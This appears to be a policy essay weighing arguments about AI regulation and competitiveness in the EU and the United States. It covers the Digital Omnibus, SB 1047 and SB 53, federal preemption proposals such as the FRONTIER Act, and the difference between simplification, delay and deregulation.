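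*Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025), a paper by the economist Mario Mariniello for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, distinguishes between two kinds of effect that a change in regulation can have. Efficiency effects change how much value there is in total, and distributive effects change who gets it. In his model, regulation produces two goods. One is total factor productivity, the part of growth that more labour or capital does not explain, which he uses as a stand-in for competitiveness. The other is "digital fairness", which covers privacy, safety and protection from discrimination. Changing a badly designed law can increase both, but otherwise more of one may mean less of the other.

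Mariniello complains that analysts often mistake an intended effect of a law for a defect. He cites a study of online retail in which removing gender bias from prediction models raised costs by 8 to 10 per cent. A company that can't use a customer's sex to predict what she will buy loses a way to make money, and legislators who ban such bias accept that loss. He makes the same point about Mario Draghi's statement that the GDPR raised the cost of data by about 20 per cent for European firms. The law requires companies to process no more personal data than they need, so data should cost them more.

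This argument shows that a loss of profit is not automatically waste, but not that the protection was worth the price. Opponents of regulation have two good arguments that it sometimes isn't. First, a small reduction in productivity growth adds up over decades, and nobody can point to the products that firms never developed. Second, existing laws may already prevent much of the harm. Heather told Congress that European consumer protection and product liability law applied to AI before the AI Act. If those laws work, the Act's benefits should include only the prevention of harm that those laws miss.

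Liability usually works only after an injury, however, and only if the injured person knows about it. A patient injured by a faulty surgical robot can probably find out what happened and sue, but a rejected job applicant usually cannot. The case for relying on existing law is therefore stronger for medical devices, which also have their own safety regime, than for software that ranks people.

People in different countries may also value the same protection differently. Bruegel's paper assumes that the typical American voter gives more weight to productivity, relative to digital fairness, than the typical European does. The National Bank of Belgium's *Eurosclerosis 2.0* attributes part of Europe's lag in innovation to deep-seated preferences, since Europeans are more averse to risk and less comfortable with disruption. On this view, some of what critics call a loss is what Europeans gave up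 to get something they wanted, though they may underestimate how much they gave up.

### What relaxing the rules would recover

Some who favour deregulation think the European Commission's Digital Omnibus does too little. EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, concluded in *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) that the obligations remained intact and that gains in competitiveness would be marginal unless the EU also dealt with the intensity of regulation. Its panel gave the package 6.55 on a scale from 0 for complete regulation to 10 for complete deregulation. This position is consistent, and it would be hard to refute by experience, because if European AI companies do no better after the Omnibus, EPICENTER can say that the EU should have cut more.

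Mariniello also wrote, in an article for Bruegel on European privacy law, that cutting reporting obligations would not give the EU a fresh start. He called for structural reform that still guarantees protection to users.

Bradford rejects the idea that regulation explains the gap between European and American technology companies. The gap itself is enormous. European companies account for less than 4 per cent of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American ones for 73 per cent. She traces it to four other causes:

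- The EU's digital market is fragmented, so a company that succeeds in one member state cannot easily expand into the rest.
- European capital markets are less developed, which limits how far a company can grow.
- Bankruptcy laws punish failure and so discourage people from taking risks.
- The EU has no active immigration policy to attract foreign talent.

Three of these, and arguably all four, are matters of law. Bradford can therefore agree that bad laws hold back European technology while denying that digital regulation is the main cause.

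In Bruegel's *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026), Mariniello notes that Europe's share of the world's high-tech research spending fell from 22 per cent in 2003 to 18 per cent in 2013, while the American share went from 55 to 53 per cent. He attributes Europe's decline to its concentration on mid-level technologies such as cars, and says the decline had nothing to do with European privacy law, which took effect in 2018, or the later AI Act.

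Mariniello is clearly right about the AI Act, since a law from 2024 can't have caused a decline that ended in 2013. His argument is weaker for privacy law, because the GDPR replaced a Data Protection Directive from 1995, so his dates don't rule out privacy rules as a cause. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whom Bradford discusses, blamed that directive, writing that there might have been no Facebook, Gmail or Amazon if the whole world had followed it strictly.

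Energy prices and investment are better evidence for Mariniello's view. Industrial electricity in the EU cost more than twice as much as in China in 2024. Between 2013 and 2024, private investment in AI totalled 471 billion dollars in the United States, 119 billion in China and around 50 billion in EU countries. Martens reports that the EU attracted only 6 per cent of the more than 35 billion dollars invested in AI start-ups in the first half of 2024.

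A critic of regulation can accept all these figures and still argue that relaxing it would help, even if it is not the main cause of the gap. The United States attracted about 420 billion dollars more than the EU over those years. If regulation accounted for 5 per cent of the difference, a share chosen only for illustration, that would be 21 billion dollars. Parliament can also amend a law faster than Europe can build power stations or unify its capital markets. Martens asks for both less regulatory uncertainty and more venture capital, which are compatible aims.

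Part of the reply is that legislators have limited time. Mariniello mentions that the political effort spent on an Omnibus might reduce the chances of a new subsidy scheme, although he leaves this out of his model. The gain also has to be weighed against the protection people give up. Though he admits that rules can burden small companies disproportionately, he finds no convincing evidence that European safeguards cause the weak performance of Europe's AI markets.

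The thought experiment about the two hiring-software companies suggests another problem with relaxing the rules. Repealing a rule that binds every seller in a market benefits all of them, including foreign ones. Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus* (2025) predicts that the package's competitiveness gains will flow mainly to American technology giants. This prediction follows from Heather's own claim that the AI Act's burdens fall on American firms. Legislators could direct more of the relief to European firms by limiting it to small companies, but large American developers would then keep their obligations, which Heather also objects to.

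Companies also do not recover what they have already spent when a rule is repealed. A firm that has set up a quality management system saves only the running costs, while rivals that ignored the deadline avoid the setup costs as well.

### What China shows

Supporters of regulation often point to China, which has strict rules and a very successful AI industry. In March 2026 Bruegel cited an estimate that the best Chinese models were only two months behind the American ones. Chinese companies must train chatbots on government-approved information, moderate content strictly and limit the data they send abroad. The government also issues new decrees frequently, and Mariniello says this creates uncertainty and discourages investment. *Europe’s AI moment* (2026), from OMFIF, a think tank on monetary policy and finance, similarly argues that regulation doesn't inherently conflict with innovation,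 and that the effect depends on whether rules are proportionate and keep pace with the technology.

China has both strict rules and a leading AI industry, so a country can have both. That doesn't show that the rules cost nothing, because nobody knows how the industry would have done without them. China also has cheaper electricity, and Csernatoni credits its position to state-backed investment and access to computing power. An industry with these advantages could bear considerable regulatory costs and still grow.

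Until very recently, according to Bradford, China left its technology companies largely free of regulation, much as the United States did. Jack Ma, a founder of Alibaba, said that a lack of regulation in the early days of the internet had allowed his company to thrive. China's experience therefore suggests that companies that are already large can keep growing after the rules tighten. It is much weaker evidence about whether new companies could become large under strict rules from the start, which is the more relevant question for Europe.

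Most of the Chinese rules that Mariniello lists also serve a different purpose from the AI Act. A company does not learn from filtering political content what it would cost to test a hiring program for age discrimination.

### What a country competes at

In this debate, "competitiveness" can mean being good at developing AI models, at adopting AI throughout the economy, or at exporting AI products and other goods that firms make with the help of AI. A country can do well at one of these and poorly at another. According to Heather's figures, American organisations produced 40 leading models in 2024, Chinese ones 15 and European ones three. Europe's record on adoption was also poor. Csernatoni, citing Draghi's 2024 report, writes that only 11 per cent of EU firms used AI, against a target of 75 per cent by 2030.

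Some economists think Europe should worry less about developing models. Mariniello argues in Bruegel's *Europe’s artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026) that Europe can gain most from sound regulation and from adopting the world's best AI. Silicon Continent's *The smart second mover* proposes something similar. It reasons that because several companies offer comparable models at collapsing prices, the profits may go to the firms that use AI well rather than those that build it. It also cites telecommunications as a warning, since European operators ended up carrying data for American companies that earned much of the money.

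An argument can fail when it moves from one meaning to another. Suppose a minister says:

> Europe built three leading models last year and America built forty. Our industry is no longer competitive. We must therefore postpone the rules on hiring software.

The minister's evidence is about developing frontier models, but the remedy applies to companies that sell or use a different kind of program. Using the word "competitive" for both makes them look connected. The EU could repeal every rule on hiring software and still build only three leading models, because those rules don't stop anyone from buying chips or raising capital.

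Defenders of regulation can make the same mistake by arguing that strict rules do little damage because Europe's future lies in adopting AI, not developing it. The high-risk duties apply to deployers as well as developers, so they affect adoption directly. A hospital or bank that finds the duties too troublesome may keep its old methods. ECIPE's concern about slow adoption is a better argument against such rules than any count of frontier models, and anyone who recommends Mariniello's strategy has to address it.

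In a 1994 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession*, the economist Paul Krugman objected to the idea of national competitiveness. Companies compete for customers and can go out of business, he argued, whereas countries are one another's customers and suppliers. When a foreign economy becomes more productive, it can therefore offer better and cheaper imports and buy more in return. A country's living standards depend mainly on its own productivity, not on how that compares with other countries' productivity. Krugman feared that leaders who thought otherwise would waste money and start trade conflicts. If he is right, a better American AI model usually benefits the European firms that can buy it.

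Clyde Prestowitz, a former American trade negotiator, replied in the same journal that countries do compete directly in some industries. When two countries make the same advanced product, such as airliners, an order for one can be a loss for the other. Frontier AI fits this description fairly well. A model costs a great deal to develop and little to copy, so a few companies may take most of the world market and its profits. Hiring software fits much less well, because small companies can make it for local customers.

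Krugman's argument also assumes that Europeans can keep buying what others make. Bruegel notes that worries about depending on the countries that develop advanced models drive the EU's present AI strategy. A foreign government could restrict access to a model, or a supplier could raise its price once customers have no alternative. These risks are a serious reason to want some frontier developers in Europe, and they may be a reason to examine what frontier duties cost those developers. They have almost no bearing on whether a program that sorts CVs should be tested.

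## Race and patchwork arguments in the United States

In the American debate over AI rules, the foreign rival is usually China. According to the race argument, safety rules slow American developers while Chinese developers carry on, so China wins. According to the patchwork argument, which doesn't depend on a foreign rival, firms pay more to follow many differing state laws than they would to follow one national law.

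Suppose ten states each require a bias test for hiring software, and the test costs the software's maker $200,000. If all ten states accept the same test, the maker pays once. If each state requires its own version, and each version after the first costs another $50,000, the maker pays $650,000. Congress could replace the ten laws with one national test that was twice as demanding and cost $400,000, and the maker would still pay $250,000 less than for the ten separate versions.

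Someone who objected only to the patchwork of state laws should welcome that national law. Someone who feared losing to China would prefer it to the ten state laws but would still want Congress to weaken or repeal it, because a Chinese competitor that sells only at home doesn't pay for the test.

The patchwork argument supports a uniform national law but not necessarily a lenient one, since fifty states with no AI law are as uniform as fifty states under a strict one. Advocates who want Congress to remove state laws and put little in their place need another reason, and they often cite competition with China. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute combined the two arguments at a discussion described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). She feared that a patchwork could disrupt innovation at a time "very critical to the global competitiveness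 of the American AI ecosystem". The two arguments are compatible, because duplicate paperwork handicaps American companies abroad as well as at home. But a strict national law would remove only the duplication, and companies would still bear the burden of complying with strict rules.

The race argument is strongest against rules that delay a release. If the best Chinese models are only two months behind, as the estimate cited by Bruegel suggests, the United States could lose its lead by waiting three months before each release. The argument is weaker against a requirement to publish a safety plan, which need not delay a release. Fear of China can also be a reason for more regulation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by both parties to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of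 the most advanced chips to China. American chipmakers would lose customers, but supporters of the ban presumably accept that because they expect China to lose more.

### "AI nationalism" in the Senate

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied how such ideas circulated in six "Oversight of AI" hearings, which a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. The 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted them by the interests they represented, then marked passages of one to six lines and grouped these into themes that recurred across the hearings.

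In Leach's account, industry witnesses and senators shared three beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. Leach calls the third belief "AI nationalism", and the race argument is one part of this nationalism. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told senators to weigh the dangers of AI against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who runs Deep Media, warned against copying China's state-driven rules and praised the American market-driven tradition, though he agreed that something had to be done. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce Communist Party values, and wondered how to promote AI that strengthened open markets and democracy.

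Leach concludes that industry representatives linked unfettered development to American values and that senators then took up the idea. The quotations don't establish that order. Coons spoke at the first hearing, before Dally testified at the third and Gupta at the fifth. The industry witnesses whom Leach quotes from the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Christina Montgomery of IBM, talked about protecting innovation and small companies, not about China. Senators may still have picked up the idea from industry outside the hearing room. Coons, however, was asking what the government should promote, which is very different from asking it to leave companies alone.

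Industry's share of the witnesses at the hearings depends on who counts as industry. In the text, Leach counts ten of sixteen participants, but the appendix lists all 21 witnesses and classes eight simply as tech industry. Five more had present or past ties to the industry. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so witnesses with ties to the industry didn't necessarily share its views.

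The patchwork argument is not among Leach's three themes, perhaps because no state had yet passed a frontier law. Industry also sounded friendlier to regulation then. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, recalls that Altman told the Senate in 2023 that regulation was "essential". Fifteen months later, his company was lobbying against a California bill.

### The fight over SB 1047

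Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, sponsored that bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have covered developers of models that cost at least $100 million to train. They would have had to disclose how they prevented large-scale harm and when they would shut a model down, and would have been liable for catastrophic harm. A new state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen them. Both chambers passed the bill easily, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024).

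Opponents of California's SB 1047 used the race argument from the start. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* warned that the bill would undermine America's global leadership in AI. Two technology trade associations, SIIA and CTA, added in their *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) that it would weaken national security. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made both the race and patchwork arguments, writing that the bill would stifle American advances, duplicate federal work and perhaps create a new patchwork. At that stage, the patchwork complaint was a prediction about what other states would do, since one frontier law in one state is not a patchwork.

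Opposition from within their own party embarrassed the bill's supporters most. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener early in August, and the committee's Democrats published her letter. She argued that developers had made most of the discoveries behind modern AI by sharing their work openly, and that by discouraging open models, the bill could have a "pernicious impact on U.S. competitiveness in AI, especially in California". Wiener replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that innovation and public safety were complementary goals.

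On 15 August Lofgren and seven other Democrats from California's delegation, among them Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. They wrote that the science of measuring and reducing AI risks was still at an early stage. They complained that Wiener had concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as disinformation and nonconsensual deepfakes. They also feared "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit".

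The AI Now Institute quotes another line from this letter, about the "innovation economy of California", as a succinct summary of the case against the bill. That makes the letter sound more one-sided than it was. Two of its objections were about evidence and about which harms matter, and a legislator could agree with both without caring about compliance costs. The economic objection was also mostly about California's economy. A state can lose a company to Texas without the United States losing anything to China, and the state's loss would still be a reason for concern.

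Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his veto message (Newsom, 2024), he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main objection was almost the opposite of the cost argument. He wrote that the bill covered only the most expensive models and could therefore give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation in a single clause. He also rejected the patchwork argument, writing that "a California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. Lofgren praised the veto and said that the federal government should handle the issue (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024).

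Newsom's stated reasons for the veto may not have been his real ones. The AI Now Institute attributes the veto to "immense pressure", and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thanked Newsom for siding with "economic growth" over "safetyism". Newsom's signing of SB 53 in 2025 gives some support to this doubt, because that bill also applies only to very large models. If size had been the decisive objection in 2024, it should have counted against SB 53 too. The two bills differ more in the duties they impose, since SB 53 leaves out the vetoed bill's new liability for catastrophic harm and its supervisory board.

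### From Paris to the moratorium

Officials in both parties had already made the race a matter of federal policy. In October 2024 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called for more investment in AI to strengthen the American position against China. President Trump instead concluded that regulation itself could make the United States lose. On taking office he ordered officials to revoke policies that acted as "barriers to American AI innovation".

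In February 2025, Vice President Vance warned at the Paris summit that excessive regulation of AI could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. The AI Now Institute summarizes the administration's message there, and at meetings in Davos and Munich, as a claim that foreign regulation was an economic attack on American companies. These complaints are in tension, because if rules hold back the country that adopts them, strict European rules should help the United States win the AI race. Those rules also burden American companies that sell in Europe, but that is a question of market access.

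House Republicans passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The moratorium would have preempted, or overridden, state laws without creating national AI rules to replace them. In a letter published by Rep. Matsui's office, California Democrats objected to "freezing vital consumer protections for a full decade" and offered to work on national legislation instead. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

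The moratorium would have ended the patchwork by removing the states' rules, so a company that wanted one clear set of rules would have got none. The patchwork argument alone therefore could not justify it, and ten years is a long time to promise that no rules will be necessary. The campaign continued after the vote, and *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating new language by November. They also failed to get preemption into that year's defence bill (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

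### Lawsuits, money and a letter to Utah

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot repeal a state's law by order, so he told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to part of the money in a 42.5 billion dollar federal broadband programme.

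Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC made the same objection in July 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override state laws like Colorado's where they conflicted.

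Pressure can work even if the legal theory behind it is weak. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued, but the state replaced the law before any court ruled. The new version is based mainly on giving people notice, and EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado may have had its own reasons for the change, so the timing doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused it.

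In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The patchwork argument supports a national standard, but the case for making it minimally burdensome depends on the race argument or some other objection to regulation. Matt Schruers, president of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, welcomed the framework's emphasis on American leadership. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called the framework "light on protection".

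A dispute in Utah that February gives a better idea of which argument mattered more to the administration. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked at Google, proposed HB 286, a frontier AI bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It used the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law. The White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the state senate. Officials who objected only to differences between states could have asked Fiefia to match the remaining terms to California's, but calling the bill unfixable ruled that out.

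### The case for one national standard

The patchwork argument deserves more serious consideration than its frequent pairing with the race argument suggests. A frontier developer usually trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so a large state that regulates training in effect regulates a product used in all fifty states. Ohio voters have no say over California's legislature, and Californians who like its rules might feel differently about rules set by Texas.

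Laws can also contradict each other, and a company can't solve that by spending more on compliance. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example that Schruers gave at a panel in December 2026. Some online safety laws require companies to verify their users' ages, while others restrict collecting or keeping the personal information needed to do so. Following the stricter law doesn't help, because each is stricter about something different. States may also define AI products differently, so a firm first has to pay a lawyer to find out which laws apply to it.

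Small firms suffer most from such differences. In the example of the ten tests, the extra 450,000 dollars would matter little to a company with a billion dollars in revenue, but it could lead a ten-person firm to sell in three states instead of ten. Schruers warned that services might withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom pointed out that delay makes the problem harder to solve, because Congress has to override each additional state law.

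The industry's estimate of the patchwork's cost is much weaker than these arguments. CCIA's chief economist calculated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about 600 billion dollars by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about 561 billion of this, or 94 per cent, is extra tax revenue that the economist expects from faster adoption of AI, based on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Very little of the total is money that anyone now spends on following differing laws. The speed of adoption would presumably also depend on how strict the national law was, so the figure can't support uniformity on its own.

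CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The count doesn't show how many of the 131 laws apply to the same company, or how many of those require different things.

### Republicans who want the states to decide

Preemption divides Republicans, many of whom believe on principle that states should govern themselves. In June 2025 Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, and 16 other Republican governors urged congressional leaders to drop the moratorium so that states could keep protecting their residents. Fiefia, a state legislator, also opposes preemption. He calls the states "laboratories of democracy" that can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. If Utah passes a bad law, Utah can repeal it and other states can avoid the mistake, whereas a bad national law affects every state at once.

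The objection is especially strong for AI because the technology has moved faster than Congress. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of a proposal to freeze state laws for that long. A legislature barred from acting for three years cannot respond to a danger that appears in the second. In June 2026 Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court" to get state measures struck down. The prediction is plausible because a company facing an expensive duty has good reason to ask a judge whether a freeze covers it.

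Some policies are hard to test state by state, though. States can test different speed limits because drivers in Utah don't change how people drive in Nevada. A rule about training a national model affects every state, which leaves no unaffected state for comparison. Fiefia partly agrees. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. His own HB 286 went beyond the role he would give states, but he defends such state action by arguing that Congress has failed to act. He beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary and plans to bring the bill back in 2027.

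### How supporters of state laws answered the cost argument

Democrats in California and New York passed frontier laws in 2025 despite pressure from Washington, and Illinois has since added its own, SB 315. They answered the cost argument mainly by exempting most companies. SB 53's fuller duties apply only to companies with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue. A company at that threshold would spend 2 per cent of its revenue on its safety framework, tests and reports if these cost 10 million dollars a year, the invented figure used earlier for a frontier developer.

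A revenue threshold deals well with the complaint that rules crush start-ups, but it doesn't address the race argument, because the companies above the threshold are the ones that compete with China's best developers. Supporters have to show that the duties don't slow those companies down much, which is easier when companies must publish a plan or report an incident than when they must wait for a licence. Newsom's objection from 2024 also applies, since a company with little revenue could build a dangerous model. Raising the threshold to protect small firms would exempt more such companies.

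Legislators can reduce the patchwork by copying one another. If several states adopt the same computing threshold and ask for similar safety plans, a developer can write one plan and send it to all of them. Fiefia co-chairs a task force of state lawmakers for this purpose. "There's concern about this state patchwork of laws, but that's why we're coming together," he said in 2025. But this coordination is voluntary, and it fails when one legislature wants something different. Connecticut passed a broad law on AI in employment, consumer services and platforms for young people in May 2026. CCIA asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, saying it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it.

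Another way to make rules acceptable to companies is to give them something in return. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have linked safety certification to protection from lawsuits. The AI Now Institute described it as letting companies certify their own models as safe and then use the certificate as a legal shield. A company might gladly pay for a certificate on those terms. But an injured person would lose the chance to sue, and estimates of compliance costs would not include that loss.

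### Preemption with national duties

In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, tried to separate the patchwork argument from the demand for weak rules. Their 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models for three years. In return, it would have required the largest developers to hire licensed independent auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as one million dollars per violation per day, which is far tougher than SB 53's maximum of one million dollars in total per violation. Scott Peters, one of the eight Democrats who had opposed SB 1047, co-sponsored the draft, which is consistent with his position in 2024 if he objected then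 to a single state making the law.

Labour unions and consumer advocates rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times. Its drafters then split it into separate bills. The safety duties went into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte promises to protect Americans from catastrophic risk, to give developers clear rules and to keep the United States "the global leader in AI". He was using the language of the race to argue for a law that imposes audits. Audits are compatible with keeping the country's lead if they are cheap enough, or if an American disaster would damage that lead more than the audits would.

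The federal proposals since 2025 differ as much in what they offer as in what they take from the states.

| Proposal | Effect on state laws | National duties offered | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | Ten-year freeze | None | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 |
| Executive Order 14365 (December 2025) | Lawsuits; loss of some broadband money | None | Cannot override state law by itself |
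| Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft (March 2026) | Overridden only where they conflict with the national law | Audits of high-risk AI for political bias; child safety tools on platforms | Draft |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Three-year freeze on laws about how models are built | Safety plans, incident reports and six-monthly audits for the largest developers | Divided into separate bills |
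| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | No new state duties on developers for risk transparency, audits or incident reports | Similar duties, scaled to the size of the developer | In committee |
| Trahan's revision (November 2026) | Only weaker state laws give way | The same, with more on incidents and on AI that helps to build AI | Outline published |

Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, calls her proposal the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It would impose new duties on industry but do little about the patchwork of state laws, most of which it would leave alone, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

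Differing state laws do most harm to small firms that sell or use ordinary AI products in many states, but the two Obernolte and Trahan bills leave the states free to regulate how people use AI, including in hiring. The bills mainly override rules for developers of large models, a handful of companies that can best afford to follow several laws at once. The June draft would have gone a little further by also overriding AB 2013, a Californian law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. A small company that sells a CV-sorting program in ten states would still have faced ten sets of rules on its use. Schruers's best argument therefore supports a bill that would also override state rules on AI use, which most state lawmakers would resist even harder.

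Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a vote by the whole House in December. In the same report, Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said that disclosure and outside audits already had support from large developers and safety advocates. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, Trahan no longer needed to give up as much for a Republican partner. On 19 November she published an outline of a revised bill with what she calls "floor preemption", which lets a state law survive if it protects people more than the national law does. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

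A floor removes only part of the patchwork. If Congress sets a high one, few states will have reason to exceed it, and companies will mostly follow a single law. Butler favours this approach and wants Congress to match the strongest protections that any state has adopted. If the floor is low, stronger state laws will accumulate much as they do now. Schruers said at the December panel that preemption for its own sake was "not really an objective", and that what mattered was having a harmonised national approach. A high floor could provide that, but the rules would be strict.

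Someone would still have to decide which law protects people more. New York gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The June draft would have given them 15 days, or 24 hours if people were in imminent danger, but it would also have required audits. If Congress kept those terms, a judge might find New York stricter on ordinary incidents and the national law stricter on urgent ones, in which case a developer would have to comply with both.

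## Simplification and double regulation in the European Union

In 2026, European legislators also had to judge whether the AI Act or product-specific laws protect people more. They were considering taking AI in factory machines and medical devices out of the AI Act and leaving it to the laws on those products. Supporters and opponents disagreed over whether this was simplification or deregulation.

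The dispute nearly blocked the Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that amended the AI Act. Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states meet, agreed on its terms on 7 May. A headline in *Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), says that the Council voted to "simplify and streamline rules". In Germany, *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Köver, 2026) reported looser duties for industry. Both descriptions fit parts of the law.

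### Simplification, deregulation and delay

Simplifying a rule reduces companies' paperwork without reducing people's protection. Deregulation reduces that protection, and delaying a rule keeps the protection the same but makes it start later. All three save companies money, so an estimate of the savings doesn't show which one legislators have chosen.

It is better to judge a change by what companies will owe the people the rule protects, who can check that they comply, and from what date. Suppose a maker of hiring software has to send a 40-page file to one authority and a 30-page file to another, and 25 pages are the same in both. Letting the company submit those 25 pages once is simplification, because both authorities still learn everything they did before. Dropping the check for age discrimination is deregulation, even if it saves the company the same number of hours. If legislators postpone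 the check by 16 months, applicants the software rejects during that time never get the protection, though later applicants will.

A delay can also exempt some products for longer than its official length. Under the text that the European Union published in July, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the delay moved the cut-off for hiring software from August 2026 to December 2027. A company that launches hiring software in October 2027 can keep selling the same version for years without meeting the high-risk duties. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Most software changes often, so many products will lose the exemption, but the rule gives companies a reason not to redesign products that still have it.

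The test needs one qualification, because legislators can exempt a product from a duty without reducing anyone's protection if the product could not have caused the harm that the duty addresses. Whether narrowing a rule reduces protection therefore depends on what the excluded products can do.

| Change in the Omnibus | What companies gain or lose | What happens to the protection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
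| Later start for high-risk duties | 16 more months for uses such as hiring, 12 more for AI in products | None from these duties in the meantime; older systems may stay exempt | Delay, with some lasting deregulation |
| Short documentation form, now also for firms somewhat larger than small and medium-sized ones | Less writing | Authorities still get the required information | Simplification |
| Cross-references between impact assessments on data protection and on fundamental rights | No repeated text | Same assessment | Simplification |
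| Shorter public registration of systems that companies classify as not high-risk | Two fewer entries | The public learns less | Simplification for companies, some loss of scrutiny |
| Weaker duty to train staff in AI | No need to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge | Less assurance that operators understand the system | Mild deregulation |
| Narrower definition of a "safety component" | Fewer AI functions in products count as high-risk | Unchanged if their failure could hurt nobody | Depends on how authorities apply it |
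| Transfer of machinery to its own law | One main law instead of two | Depends on rules the Commission must still adopt | Open until 2028 |
| Ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent | New duties | More protection | New regulation |

Under the EU's AI Act, a company can avoid the main duties if it decides that its product poses no significant risk, even though the product is meant for a high-risk field such as hiring. The original Act required such companies to enter the product in a public database. The Commission proposed abolishing this requirement, which would have let companies exempt themselves almost unnoticed. The presidency of the Council of the EU restored the requirement but removed two items from the form, including a summary of the company's reasons, and the final law follows this version. Authorities can still demand the full assessment, but rejected job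 applicants and journalists can't.

One change that fits none of the categories lets companies use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to look for bias in more kinds of AI system than before, under strict conditions. This could give applicants fairer treatment at some risk to the privacy of the people in the data. According to Caroli's *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (2026), legislators of all parties accepted this trade-off.

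### From open letters to the Omnibus

Between 2023 and 2026, European companies made much the same complaint about several different AI rules. In June 2023 more than 150 executives, from companies such as Siemens, Airbus, Renault and Heineken, signed an open letter against Parliament's draft of the AI Act. They objected mainly to its rules for the general-purpose models behind chatbots and warned that the draft would endanger Europe's competitiveness. That November the French, German and Italian governments proposed codes of conduct for developers of such models instead of binding rules. In September 2024 Meta organised another open letter, largely about data protection authorities' restrictions on the use of Europeans' data for training.

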